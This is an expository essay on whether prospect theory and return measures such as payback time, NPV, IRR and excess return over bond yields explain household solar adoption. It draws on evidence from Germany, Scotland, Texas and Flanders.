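# Can prospect theory predict technology uptake? Evidence from household energy investments

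## Household energy investments and the basics of prospect theory

A household that buys rooftop solar panels pays a large sum upfront and recovers it over about 20 years through lower electricity bills and payments for the power it sells. The owners have to decide whether the purchase is worthwhile and when to make it. They might wait because panel prices may fall further, or hurry because the government may cut its subsidy next month. Insulation and efficient heating involve similar decisions. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people choose when they judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point rather than by their final wealth. Some energy researchers have built it into models of how many households will buy, and in which month.

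Governments want such forecasts because they set the subsidies. A payment that is too low attracts few buyers, and one that is too high can commit taxpayers or electricity customers to decades of needless expense. Klein and Deissenroth (2017) argue in *When Do Households Invest in Solar Photovoltaics* that policymakers have little guidance on how high to set the payment or when to change it, so subsidy schemes often miss their targets. Solar modules had become about 80% cheaper in the decade before the paper was published, and German officials had to keep cutting the payment to catch up, at first once a year and from April 2012 every month.

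Rooftop systems change how much power a utility must supply from elsewhere, so a utility that underestimates their adoption may build a gas-fired plant it does not need. Some planners guard against this by deciding in advance what level of rooftop adoption would lead them to build or postpone a plant, but they still need a rough idea of when adoption will reach that level.

### Putting a number on the purchase

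Suppose a household can buy solar panels for €10,000. The panels produce 8,000 kilowatt-hours a year, and the household sells all of this electricity to the grid at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, earning €800 a year for 20 years. These round figures are illustrative and leave out maintenance, tax and the gradual decline in the panels' output. The 10 cents is a feed-in tariff, a price guaranteed for a set number of years for electricity fed into the grid. In Germany, the guarantee lasts 20 years from the day the system starts operating, so a later cut to the tariff affects only systems that start operating after it.

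The simplest measure of the purchase is its payback time, the years of savings or income needed to recover the purchase cost. Here that is 10,000 / 800, or 12.5 years. The calculation leaves out everything that happens afterwards. If the panels failed after 13 years, the payback time would still be 12.5 years, although the household would finish only €400 ahead instead of €6,000. For this reason Short, Packey and Holt (1995), in *A Manual for the Economic Evaluation of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy*, generally advise against ranking investments by payback, but they recommend it as a quick gauge of how long the buyer's money is at risk.

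Net present value (NPV) counts every year, but counts distant money for less. It is the sum of future cash flows, discounted to today, minus the purchase cost:

NPV = −C₀ + Σ Cₙ / (1 + r)ⁿ

C₀ is the purchase cost, Cₙ the net income in year n, and r the discount rate. At a discount rate of 2%, the first €800 payment is worth €784 today and the twentieth is worth €538. All 20 payments together are worth €13,081, so the NPV is €3,081 and the purchase is profitable. At 5%, the same payments are worth €9,970, and the household would be €30 worse off in today's money than if it had invested the money at 5%.

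The NPV is therefore zero at a discount rate just below 5%, which is the internal rate of return (IRR). As Short and colleagues point out, an investor can compare the IRR directly with the return on a bond. Models of household solar make this comparison using a risk-free rate, the return on an investment treated as safe, in this case government bonds. The panels in the example earn about three percentage points more than bonds that yield 2%, but no more than bonds that yield 5%.

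IRR and NPV give the same answer on whether one ordinary system is worth buying, but they can disagree about which of two investments is better. Short and colleagues compare two three-year projects that each cost $10,000. One returns $3,000, $5,000 and then $10,000, and the other returns $9,000, $4,000 and then $2,000. The project with the early money has the higher IRR (31.8% against 28.9%), but at a 12% discount rate it has the lower NPV ($2,648 against $3,782). A researcher who predicts purchases from "profitability" may therefore get different predictions depending on which measure they use.

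Now let the government announce that systems connected from next month will get 9 cents instead of 10.

| | Connect this month (10 cents) | Connect next month (9 cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | €800 | €720 |
| Payback time | 12.5 years | 13.9 years |
| IRR | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| NPV at 2% | €3,081 | €1,773 |

The purchase has a positive NPV in either month, so a household that checked only for a positive NPV would have no reason to prefer one date. But buying in the earlier month is worth €1,308 more, which gives a household that compares the dates a reason to hurry even without prospect theory. Prospect theory adds a claim about how heavily the threatened loss of €1,308 weighs in the decision.

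### From total wealth to gains and losses

The standard economic account of risky choice is expected utility. A person with wealth w faces outcomes xₙ with probabilities pₙ and picks the option with the highest value of

U = Σ pₙ · u(w + xₙ)

The function u turns final wealth into satisfaction. Economists usually assume that it flattens as wealth grows, so an extra €1,000 adds less satisfaction for a rich household than for a poor one. In this model, people dislike risk only because of this flattening.

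Expected utility theory explains choices about large risks better than choices about small ones, because almost any smooth utility curve is nearly straight over a small range of wealth, which implies almost no aversion to small risks. In their survey *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2018) describe a proof by the economist Matthew Rabin. If the theory is right, someone who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. Refusing the small bet seems ordinary, but hardly anyone would refuse the large one if the prize were a billion dollars.

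Kahneman and Tversky found a different difficulty in their own experiments. They asked people to imagine receiving 1,000 and then choose between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000. Most took the certain 500. In another version, people imagined receiving 2,000 and then chose between a certain loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. Most took the gamble. Both problems offer the same final wealth, either 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, so the answers should have matched if only final wealth mattered. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation, as O'Donoghue and Sprenger relate it, is that people ignored the initial payment and looked only at what followed, which was a gain in one problem and a loss in the other.

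Prospect theory therefore replaces u(w + x) with a value function v(x), where x is the distance from a reference point, the state against which an outcome counts as a gain or a loss. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the function the form that most applied work now uses:

v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses (x < 0)

The exponent α sets the curvature. When α is below 1, each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. The multiplier λ measures loss aversion, or how many times as heavily a loss weighs as a gain of the same size; λ = 1 means no loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman estimated α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. A gain of 100 then has a value of 100^0.88, about 57.5, and a loss of 100 has a value of −2.25 × 57.5, about −129.5. Doubling the gain to 200 raises its value to 105.9, a little less than double. If the values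 of gains and losses add, a gain of about 251 cancels a loss of 100.

The numbers come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each attended three one-hour sessions for a flat $25. A computer showed a gamble, such as a 25% chance of $150 and a 75% chance of $50, beside a list of certain amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second, finer list narrowed down the amount at which the student switched. To measure loss aversion, the experimenters fixed a possible loss and varied the possible gain until the student found a 50-50 bet acceptable. The median student required a possible gain of $61 to risk losing $25, and $202 to risk losing $100.

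Tversky and Kahneman offered 0.88 and 2.25 as a compact description of their data, though energy modelers often treat them as constants. They called estimating such a model "problematic" and relied mainly on the general pattern of choices. The parameters describe the data only loosely. With the published medians, the full theory predicts that people will accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the prize is at least about $274, but the median student asked for $202. The amounts were also hypothetical and at most a few hundred dollars, while a solar system costs thousands. Researchers have since estimated λ in many other settings.

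The other half of the theory concerns probabilities. People do not treat a 5% chance as half of a 10% chance; they give small probabilities too much weight and moderate and large ones too little. Tversky and Kahneman describe this with a weighting function,

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With the figure for gains, a 5% chance counts as about 13% and a 90% chance as about 71%. In the experiment the median student valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, nearly three times its average payout. (The 1992 version applies the function to the chance of doing at least this well, or at least this badly, and gives each outcome the difference between neighboring values. With a single possible prize this comes to the same thing.) Together with the curved value function, the weights produce a pattern that 22 of the 25 students showed in full: caution over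 likely gains and unlikely losses, and an appetite for risk over unlikely gains and likely losses. A household that thought there was a small chance of its inverter burning out in the first year might, on this account, fear it out of all proportion.

### Loss aversion without a gamble

A feed-in tariff removes much of the uncertainty from buying solar panels, because the rate and term are known and sunshine averages out over 20 years. Prospect theory was developed from choices between gambles, so it is reasonable to ask whether it applies to such a purchase.

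Tversky and Kahneman (1991), in *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, extended the theory to this kind of case. Their central assumption is that losses and disadvantages affect preferences more than gains and advantages do, even when every outcome is certain. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *Anomalies*, give the example of an economist they knew who had bought Bordeaux at $10 a bottle that would later fetch $200 at auction. He sometimes drank a bottle, but he would neither buy nor sell one at $200. Standard theory has trouble explaining this, since a bottle should be worth either more than $200 to him or less. Loss aversion explains it because selling means losing a bottle he has, buying means gaining one he lacks, and the loss weighs more. This gap between what people demand for something they own and what they would pay to get it is called the endowment effect.

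The extension allows a model of solar purchases to keep the value function and drop probability weighting, as Klein and Deissenroth do in their model of German installations. It does not settle what counts as a loss, and a household with a solar quote has several possible reference points. One is its present position, with €10,000 in the bank and no solar panels. If the owners treat the payment as a loss and the €13,081 of discounted income as a separate gain, the 1992 parameters give the loss a value of about −7,450 and the gain a value of about 4,190, so they do not buy. If they net the two sums first, they see a gain of €3,081 and buy. Another possible reference point is today's tariff. Waiting until after the announced cut then counts as a loss, and loss aversion pushes them to sign this month.

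So the same theory with the same parameters can predict a refusal, a purchase or a rushed purchase, depending on the reference point. O'Donoghue and Sprenger treat the question of what the reference point is as a major research topic. They note that anyone who applies the theory has to make assumptions, often unstated, about how people sort outcomes into gains and losses. In household energy, these assumptions probably matter more than whether λ is 2 or 2.5.

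### Describing, fitting and forecasting

Three claims about prospect theory are easy to confuse: that it describes how individuals choose, that a model based on it fits past totals of household purchases, and that such a model can forecast future totals. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

The laboratory work shows how individual students respond to gambles, and the wine drinker example suggests that people respond similarly to goods. To predict monthly solar installations from this, a modeler has to add a reference point, a measure of profitability and a rule for how many households are considering solar. The predicted total could therefore be wrong even if the theory is right about every household.

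A model can also match total installations without showing how buyers made their decisions. If installations triple in the month before a tariff cut, buyers may have dreaded a loss, or they may have done the arithmetic in the table above and found €1,308. Their installers could also have telephoned every undecided customer and told them to sign. The monthly count would be the same in each case. Klein and Deissenroth's model reproduces most of the ups and downs in German installations from 2006 to 2014, but they accept that most buyers probably do not follow the reasoning in the model.

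Forecasting is a harder test than fitting because modelers usually choose at least one constant, such as the factor that converts attractiveness into installations per month, by finding the value that best matches the record. Comparing the model with that same record measures its in-sample fit, so some agreement is built in. Each additional adjustable constant increases that agreement, including agreement with chance events that will never recur. An out-of-sample test compares the model's predictions with data not used to build or fit it. For example, a researcher could set the constants using data up to 2012 and predict 2013 and 2014, or test a model made for Germany on Italy. Building a model includes choosing its equations, so a researcher who has seen sharp peaks before each tariff cut and then chooses an equation that produces them has used the data, even if no constant was fitted to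 it.

Even a successful test of this kind can overstate how well a model forecasts. Someone who predicts 2014 installations after the fact can use that year's actual tariffs, system prices and bond yields. A ministry forecasting next year's installations has to estimate those too, and an error in the expected price of panels may outweigh any accuracy gained from the behavioral part of the model. Klein and Deissenroth thought that their method could be used for forecasting, but declined to do so until someone had validated it on a second case.

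## Measuring the return on solar above the risk-free rate

Before adding gains and losses to their model, Klein and Deissenroth examined how much of the history of German solar installations could be explained by profitability alone. They estimated the return on solar for each month, subtracted the yield on government bonds, and converted the difference into a number of installations. Their prospect theory terms take this result as an input, so any error in it carries through to the finished model.

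The data cover about 700,000 systems smaller than 10 kWp that Germans installed between 2006 and 2014. (A kilowatt-peak, or kWp, is the capacity to produce one kilowatt under standard test conditions.) Klein and Deissenroth got the data from the grid operators and the network regulator, and assumed that every system this small was on a roof. Germany is a good case because the basic offer, a tariff fixed for 20 years, stayed the same while its value changed. The government cut the tariff for new systems in steps, while panel prices fell at a different pace. Monthly installations spiked before the cuts. The study stops in 2014 because households then began to buy batteries, which considerably change the economics of a solar system.

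### The average return on 100,000 possible systems

The profitability calculation resembles the earlier one for a €10,000 system that earns €800 a year, but it includes the costs that the example left out. The electricity a system produces in year n is

Eₙ = s · γ · PR · H · (1 − d)ⁿ

where s is the system's size in kWp, H the yearly sunshine on a perfectly angled roof, γ a penalty for a worse angle, PR the share of output that remains after losses in the equipment, and d the panels' yearly decline. With the most common values, one kWp produces 1,253 × 0.98 × 0.84, or about 1,030 kilowatt-hours a year, before any decline.

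The household sells most of the electricity it generates at the feed-in tariff. It uses up to 20% itself, most often about 5%, and the model values that share at the retail price of electricity whenever that price is higher than the tariff. The model also includes the bonus that the government paid from January 2009 to March 2012 for electricity that households used themselves. The costs are the purchase price and yearly maintenance of about 1.5% of that price.

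Maintenance of €150 a year lowers the IRR of the €10,000 system from 5.0% to 2.6%, and a 0.5% yearly decline in output lowers it further, to 2.0%. Together, they eliminate the system's three-percentage-point advantage over a 2% bond.

Roofs differ, so Klein and Deissenroth did not rely on one typical system. They had a computer draw 100,000 possible systems, each with its own size, angle, sunshine, price and so on, and calculated the NPV of each one at discount rates from −10% to 15%, in half-point steps. At each rate they recorded the share of systems with a positive NPV. This share shrinks as the rate rises, and the systems that drop out at each step reveal their IRR. Suppose that all systems have a positive NPV at 2%, 70% at 3%, 20% at 4% and none at 5%. Then 30% of them have an IRR between 2% and 3%, 50% between 3% and 4%, and 20% between 4% and 5%. Klein and Deissenroth's formula counts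 each group at the lower end of its range, which gives a mean IRR of 2.9% here:

mean IRR = Σ r · [Θ(r) − Θ(r + Δr)]

Θ(r) is the share with a positive NPV at discount rate r, and Δr is the size of the step. Using the lower end understates the mean by about half a step, or a quarter of a percentage point in the actual study. This does no harm, because a later scaling constant absorbs any error that is the same in every month.

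Errors that change over time are more serious. The model draws the share of electricity used at home from the same range in 2014 as in 2006, although households had more reason to use their own power once the tariff fell below the retail price. It also holds the retail price at its installation-day level for all 20 years. A buyer who expected electricity to become more expensive would have expected a higher return than the model calculates, particularly toward the end of the period.

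The mean IRR peaked at the end of 2009 and again at the end of 2011, both times just before a tariff cut. After the cuts of 2012 it was sometimes negative, yet people kept buying. Klein and Deissenroth point out that even when the mean is negative, some systems have an IRR well above zero. They are right, but this also raises doubt about using the mean at all. The simulation includes badly angled roofs whose owners would probably never buy, and two months with the same mean can have very different numbers of systems that return more than a bond. The share of systems with a positive NPV at the current bond yield would measure this directly, and Klein and Deissenroth had already done most of the calculations needed.

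### Subtracting the bond yield

The next step is to subtract the risk-free rate ρ, for which Klein and Deissenroth used the average yield on German public-sector bonds:

π = IRR − ρ

They reason that solar competes with other investments, so a lower return becomes acceptable when other investments pay less. They report that the bond yield fell from about 4–5% in 2006–2008 to less than 1% in 2014. A solar system with an IRR of 4% would have earned no more than a bond in 2006–2008 but over three percentage points more in 2014.

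To get from the excess return π to a number of installations, they used an exponential function:

u = e^(κπ)

installations per month = c · u

They set κ to 20, the number of years the tariff lasts, and chose c so that the modelled total of installations matched the recorded total. The value of c came to about 7,846, which is the modelled number of installations in a month when solar and bonds pay the same return.

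| Excess return | Modelled installations per month |
|---|---|
| −3 points | 4,306 |
| 0 | 7,846 |
| +1 point | 9,583 |
| +3.5 points | 15,799 |

In the formula, a fall in bond yields has the same effect as an equal rise in the return on solar. If yields fall by one percentage point, modelled uptake rises by 22% (e^0.2 = 1.22), and a fall of about 3.5 points doubles it. The average yield on German public bonds was 4.3% in 2007, according to *Yields on German securities* (2026) from the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. The fall to below 1% in 2014 nearly doubles the modelled number of installations, even if solar itself becomes no more profitable.

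The exponential formula assumes compound interest, which solar panels do not earn. Money that grows at a rate r for 20 years grows by a factor of e^(20r), so e^(20π) is the final wealth of someone who earned the solar return divided by that of someone who earned the bond return. But solar panels pay out cash every year, and the owner cannot put €800 back into the same roof at the same return. For the same simple €10,000 system, with an IRR of 5% and bonds at 2%, the formula puts the solar owner about 80% ahead of the bondholder after 20 years. If the owner instead puts each year's income into 2% bonds, the lead is only 31%.

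Even with the right ratio, we could not calculate how many people buy, because the theory of compound interest does not imply that the number of buyers is proportional to final wealth. Klein and Deissenroth chose the exponential partly because earlier researchers had fitted similar curves. It is probably best to treat κ = 20 as a reasonable guess at how strongly households respond to returns.

### How well profitability fits the record

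Klein and Deissenroth calculated the Pearson correlation between each version of their measure and monthly installations. This correlation is 1 when two series rise and fall together along a perfect straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Its square is the share of the variation that a straight line can account for.

| Measure | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean IRR | 0.47 | 22% |
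| Excess return (π) | 0.57 | 32% |
| Exponential utility (u) | 0.62 | 38% |

Subtracting the bond yield improves the fit, and the exponential improves it a little further. The resulting curve follows the broad rise and fall of German installations but largely misses the spikes within each year. Klein and Deissenroth later add loss aversion to account for these spikes.

Klein and Deissenroth take the improvement as support for including the risk-free rate, and say that it agrees with Leepa and Unfried (2013), *Effects of a cut-off in feed-in tariffs on photovoltaic capacity*. They acknowledge, however, that Leepa and Unfried's time-series study cannot establish causal relationships. Their own study has the same weakness. Bond yields mostly fell over these nine years, so subtracting them adds a gradual upward trend to the return on solar. Anything else that grew slowly, such as the number of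 installers or of neighbors with panels, might have improved the correlation just as much. Replacing the bond yield with a straight line through time would help check this, but Klein and Deissenroth do not report such a comparison.

Bond yields alone do not explain the number of installations. *Photovoltaik- und Batteriespeicherzubau in Deutschland in Zahlen* (Reuther and Kost, 2024) counts German solar systems of all sizes in the official register. Annual installations rose from 76,000 in 2007 to 259,000 in 2011, then fell to 72,000 in 2014 while bond yields kept falling. The model can account for the decline because the return on solar also fell. From 2007 to 2011, the public bond yield dropped by 1.9 percentage points, which by the formula should have increased installations by 46%, but they more than tripled. Most of the growth must therefore have come from better returns on solar or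 from something outside the formula, and it is hard to tell how much the bond yield contributed.

### What the bond yield leaves out

Klein and Deissenroth call π the "risk-adjusted" return, but subtracting a risk-free rate only gives the extra return an investor earns for taking a risk, without adjusting for how large that risk is. Two systems with an IRR of 5% have the same π even if one sells all its power at a guaranteed tariff and the other depends on the future price of electricity. To adjust for risk, a modeler would have to subtract the return on an investment about as risky as solar.

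The choice of benchmark can change the direction of the prediction. According to the Bundesbank, the yield on public bonds fell from 4.3% in 2007 to 4.0% in 2008, as investors looked for safety in the financial crisis, while the yield on corporate bonds rose from 5.0% to 6.3%. If the return on solar stays the same, the formula predicts 6% more installations in 2008 than in 2007 with public bonds as the benchmark, and 23% fewer with corporate bonds. Public bonds are the better match for tariff income, because German law guaranteed that income, but a worse match for savings on the electricity bill, which made up more of the benefit as tariffs fell. Bonds are also easier to sell than part of a rooftop solar system.

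It also seems unlikely that many households check bond yields before buying solar panels. Reuther and Kost write that private owners expect lower returns than other investors and often care most about non-financial benefits, such as independence from the grid or a contribution to the energy transition. Interest rates could still have an effect. A family whose savings account pays almost nothing may find solar more appealing even if it doesn't follow bond yields, and the bond yield could then serve as a proxy for the savings rate. It would be a poor proxy for the rate faced by a family that has no savings and has to borrow.

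### When interest rates rose

German bond yields rose quickly after 2021, which allows a rough test of the formula on years that Klein and Deissenroth did not use. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Interest Rates*, the yield on long-term German government bonds rose from −0.37% in 2021 to 2.43% in 2023. If nothing else had changed, the formula would have predicted a 43% fall in installations.

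Reuther and Kost instead count a more than fourfold rise in new systems, from 235,000 in 2021 to 1,023,000 in 2023. Many of these were small sets of panels that people hang on a balcony and plug into a socket, but these alone do not explain the growth. Systems of up to 10 kW on buildings made up 42% of the 2023 total, or about 430,000, far more than the number of new systems of all kinds in 2021. For the formula to produce that growth, the IRR would have had to rise by almost six percentage points.

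Returns did improve. ZEW (2025), an economic research institute in Mannheim, reports that profitability was close to zero until the new government raised feed-in tariffs, and that high electricity prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine made generating power at home more valuable. Inflation also complicates the comparison, because it tends to push up bond yields but can also push up the electricity prices that solar owners avoid. A household that uses much of its own power should therefore compare solar with the bond yield after inflation. For these reasons the boom does not refute the formula, but a correct forecast of bond yields would have been little help to someone who missed the change in electricity prices.

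The slump came later, with new rooftop capacity in systems of up to 30 kW falling by 25% in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Germany adds 17.5 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). ESS News' *German Solar Association confirms more storage, less solar capacity installed* reports that private rooftop installations fell another 21% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier. Bond yields were higher than during the boom, and on December 2, 2026, dpa-AFX's *Deutsche Anleihen geben etwas nach* (2026) put the ten-year yield at 3.34%. But that is only about 0.9 percentage points above the 2023 average, a difference for which the formula predicts a 17% decline. The market may also have been running out of eager buyers. Clean Energy Wire's *Demand for home PV slows in Germany* reports that the number of household systems grew from 1.7 million in early 2020 to 4.1 million at the end of 2025.

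In the United States, the industry blamed interest rates much sooner, and for a different reason. pv magazine's *High interest rates, regulatory changes crushing US residential solar* (2023) describes how higher rates made the loans that companies offered homeowners less attractive. Electricity prices had also stopped rising and regulations had changed, so the slump is weak evidence about the size of any interest-rate effect. But the article describes an effect through the cost of borrowing, which Klein and Deissenroth's formula omits.

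### What an interest-free loan did in Scotland

Scotland provides much better evidence on borrowing. In 2017 its government began offering homeowners interest-free loans for solar panels, and England had no similar scheme. *Adoption, incidence and welfare impacts of interest-free loans* (Cass, Sato and Saussay, 2026) compares 1,535 small areas in Scotland with 1,172 in England that had similar housing, sunshine, property prices and past solar uptake. The areas averaged about 650 households. Both countries had the same feed-in tariff, which was falling and which closed to new systems in 2019.

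Before the loan, the Scottish areas installed as many systems as the English ones or slightly fewer. Between 2017 and 2021, the loan added an average of 0.76 installations per area per year, slightly more than the entire 2016 average of 0.73.

Klein and Deissenroth's formula gives an effect of zero because the loan does not change what the panels earn or what a government bond yields, so the excess return is the same on both sides of the border. But the difference is large for a household that has to raise the money. The table below shows the NPV of the €10,000 system, which earns €800 a year for 20 years, if the household pays upfront or repays a loan in ten equal yearly installments. The 7% loan rate and the two discount rates come from Cass and colleagues' example. The higher discount rate is close to what researchers have inferred from the choices of solar buyers in Belgium and the UK.

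| How the household pays | NPV at a 7.5% discount rate | NPV at a 15% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Upfront | −€1,844 | −€4,993 |
| Loan at 7% | −€1,617 | −€2,138 |
| Interest-free loan | +€1,292 | −€11 |

With the interest-free loan, the purchase becomes worthwhile for the more patient household, and the impatient one almost breaks even. The interest-free loan also reduces the yearly shortfall. A 7% loan costs €1,424 a year, so the household must pay €624 more than its solar income every year for a decade. With the interest-free loan, it must pay €200 more.

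One could try to repair the formula by replacing the bond yield with the household's loan rate. Cutting that rate from 7% to zero would then multiply installations by about four (e^1.4 = 4.06). The Scottish result is not directly comparable, because uptake in the matched English areas was falling, so the loan probably more than doubled uptake relative to what would otherwise have happened. The loan was also capped at £2,500, rising to £5,000 from May 2018, and some buyers would have paid cash anyway.

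A more basic problem is that the loan changed two things at once. It made borrowing cheaper, and it may have given money to people whom a bank would have turned away or who would never have asked. The effect was largest in the areas with the lowest property values, with 2.1 additional installations against 1.2 in the areas with the highest. This fits with a lack of cash holding people back, but Cass and colleagues say they cannot isolate which of the reasons for households' high discount rates mattered most. If much of the effect came from access to credit, a one-point change in the interest rate on ordinary loans might have a far smaller effect than we would infer from the Scottish numbers.

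The period after the loans ended in 2023 adds only a little evidence. Renewable Energy Magazine (2026) cites industry figures that show a steep fall in installations, but the industry is campaigning to bring the loans back, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of ending the loans from the effects of other changes in those years.

Some modelers already use borrowing costs. *Molehills into mountains* (2020), a simulation of 261 Australian households with solar panels and batteries, assumes that families add the purchase to their mortgage and discounts their savings at 6%, the ten-year average rate on standard variable home loans. That rate is sensible for people who can extend a mortgage, but too high for a retired couple with money in the bank. A model of a whole country would need data on how many buyers pay cash and how many borrow, since a single risk-free rate cannot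 represent both groups.

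## Payback times and the discount rates that purchases imply

Klein and Deissenroth acknowledge that a large share of solar adopters rely on gut feeling and simple rules such as payback time, rather than a comparison with bond yields. They cite Salm, Hille and Wüstenhagen (2016), *What are retail investors' risk-return preferences towards renewable energy projects?*, a survey of 1,990 Germans. The University of St. Gallen's *Energy transition in Germany* (2016) reports that 35% of those surveyed relied on a simple assessment of the payback period and 27% said they trusted their gut feeling. But the survey was about investing in shared wind, solar and other renewable projects, and its respondents were not people who had bought solar panels. About a third of the potential investors would have put in at most €1,000, and people who go by instinct with that amount may be more careful when spending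 €10,000 on their own roof.

*Diffusion of environmentally-friendly energy technologies* (Rai and Sigrin, 2013) provides better evidence, from a survey of 365 Texas households that already had solar panels. To judge the investment, 66% had used payback time, 27% the IRR, 25% the net monthly savings and 7% the NPV. Some had used more than one measure, and 10% had made no estimate. Solar Power World's *Under the roof* (2012) reports that the payback times they gave ran from 1.5 to 35 years, mostly between 7 and 10. The respondents were richer, older and better educated than the average Texan, so if anything we would expect them to use the more sophisticated measures more than other people do. The survey excluded anyone who had worked out a payback time and decided against solar.

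### Turning a payback time into a return

If a system saves the same amount every year, its payback time and its lifetime N together determine its IRR:

payback time = [1 − (1 + IRR)^−N] / IRR

| Payback time | IRR if it lasts 10 years | 20 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 10.6% | 15.8% | 16.3% |
| 8 years | 4.3% | 10.9% | 11.7% |
| 10 years | 0% | 7.8% | 8.8% |

A boiler that pays for itself in eight years is a mediocre investment if it lasts 10 years, while solar panels with the same payback time are a very good one if they last 20. A household that applies the same payback limit to both will buy too many boilers and too few panels. The return on panels is only slightly higher if they last 25 years instead of 20, so a household that compares only solar offers loses little by ignoring the exact lifetime.

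Among systems with the same lifetime and level annual savings, a shorter payback always means a higher IRR. A household that judges panels by payback time will therefore respond to cheaper panels or a higher tariff in the same direction as the households in Klein and Deissenroth's model. The two rules differ when bond yields fall, because this raises the excess return but does not change the payback time. If most German buyers used payback, the bond yield could have affected them only indirectly, for instance by making them accept a longer payback time.

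*Impact of Different Economic Performance Metrics on the Perceived Value of Solar Photovoltaics* (2011), a report from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, finds that financing terms can greatly change a system's internal rate of return and net present value while hardly affecting its simple payback time. Scotland's interest-free loans left the payback time on the €10,000 system at 12.5 years, but uptake rose. So either many Scottish buyers did not use payback time, or they used it only after checking whether they could raise the money.

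With a payback limit, a small change in the tariff can also reverse a household's decision. A household that requires payback within 13 years would buy at a tariff of 10 cents, where payback takes 12.5 years, but not at 9 cents, where it takes 13.9 years.

### Inferring a discount rate from a choice

Economists often use a household's purchase decision to infer its implicit discount rate, the rate that would make the decision consistent with maximizing NPV. A single decision gives only an upper or lower limit on that rate. A household that buys the €10,000 system for a return of €800 a year has a rate of at most 5%, and one that turns down an eight-year payback on 20-year panels has a rate of at least 10.9%.

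Rai and Sigrin narrowed down households' discount rates by asking whether they would still have installed their panels if the price had been $1,000 higher, $2,000 higher, and so on up to $5,000. They used the answers to estimate how much more each household would have paid, and found the discount rate at which the system's NPV equaled that amount. The average rate was 7% for households that had bought their panels and 21% for those that had leased them.

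These figures depend heavily on what the researchers assume the owners expected. A buyer who looks impatient may have expected lower electricity prices than the researchers assumed. The 7% is for a baseline in which electricity prices rise by 2.6% a year. With faster price growth, no maintenance costs and slightly more durable panels, the same buyers' answers imply an average rate of 18%. With more pessimistic assumptions, the average is 6%.

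The gap between the average discount rates of buyers and lessees is also uncertain. Rai and Sigrin left out 55 owners who would have paid at least $5,000 more, because the survey did not ask about larger amounts. These owners had the lowest discount rates, so leaving them out raises both averages. The $5,000 limit probably matters more for lessees, who typically paid around $4,000 upfront, compared with $15,000 for buyers. An extra $5,000 would have more than doubled the typical lessee's upfront payment, and a lessee who would have refused that increase is almost certain to have a high implicit rate.

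### What Flemish households gave up

*Subsidies and Time Discounting in New Technology Adoption* (De Groote and Verboven, 2018) provides the most careful estimate for solar. It covers every residential system installed between 2006 and 2012 in Flanders, the northern part of Belgium. The Flemish government subsidized solar power mainly through certificates. A household received one for each megawatt-hour its panels produced and could sell it to the grid operator at a guaranteed price. For systems installed up to the end of 2009, the price was €450 per certificate for 20 years, or about €1,530 a year for a 4 kW system. The owner also saved on electricity bills and, until late 2011, could claim a tax credit.

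The government then repeatedly cut the certificate price for new systems, usually announcing each cut a few months ahead. The price fell to €350 in January 2010 and then in steps to €210 by July 2012. From August 2012, new owners got €90 per certificate, for 10 years instead of 20. Meanwhile, the price of a 4 kW system dropped from €21,700 in May 2009 to €8,800 at the end of 2012.

De Groote and Verboven calculate that buying solar panels was profitable throughout at a discount rate of 3% after inflation, roughly the market rate. But few households bought them before 2009. Installations then grew, with a sharp peak before each subsidy cut, and by the end of 2012 about 220,000 households, or 8.3%, had panels.

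A household that does not buy a profitable system may undervalue the income, or it may sensibly be waiting for panels to get cheaper. To separate the two, De Groote and Verboven built a model in which each household decides every month whether to buy one of five sizes of system or wait. Buying is final, and waiting keeps the option of buying later:

value of buying now = q − a · p

value of waiting = β · (expected value of next month's choice)

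Here q is the general appeal of the system, a is how strongly households respond to money, and β is the monthly discount factor, the value today of one euro received next month. The net price p is the upfront cost minus all future benefits discounted by β. Each household also has a random taste for each option, so some households buy in any given month.

The difficult term is the expected value of next month's choice, since nobody knows what Flemish households thought the government would do next. De Groote and Verboven get around this by using what actually happened. If many people bought next month, buying next month must have been attractive, and they assume that households' forecasts were right on average. With one size of system and β close to 1, the model boils down to

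ln(buyers this month / buyers next month) ≈ constant − a · (p this month − p next month)

To find β, De Groote and Verboven compared how purchases responded to money now and money later. Suppose that €1,000 off the price attracts as many buyers as €2,000 of extra certificate income, valued at the market rate. Households must then value each euro of that future income at 50 cents. The certificate cuts changed only future income, while falling panel prices changed only the upfront cost. Installers might have raised prices when demand was strong, so De Groote and Verboven isolated the part of the price that followed the cost of Chinese solar modules, which Flemish demand was unlikely to affect.

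De Groote and Verboven estimate a monthly discount factor (β) of 0.9884, which corresponds to a real implicit discount rate of 15% a year. Households were willing to pay only about €0.50 upfront for €1 of future benefits valued at the market rate (the paper's formula gives €0.46, which it rounds up). The standard error of the annual rate is 3.4 percentage points, so the data are compatible with rates from about 8% to 22%, but not with 3%.

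The 15% discount rate hardly changes if the model leaves out waiting (14.8%), or if only a tenth of Flemish households could ever have installed panels (15.1%). De Groote and Verboven also estimated a separate discount factor for the value of waiting, but the estimate was too imprecise to be useful. The 15% therefore comes almost entirely from the trade-off between upfront costs and later subsidies, and the rush to install before each subsidy cut contributes little.

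For a system that earns the same income each year for 20 years, a 15% discount rate is equivalent to a payback limit of 6.3 years. At 3%, the limit would be 14.9 years. Given the uncertainty in the 15% estimate, the limit could be about 4.5 to 10 years, a range that includes most of the payback times that Texan owners reported.

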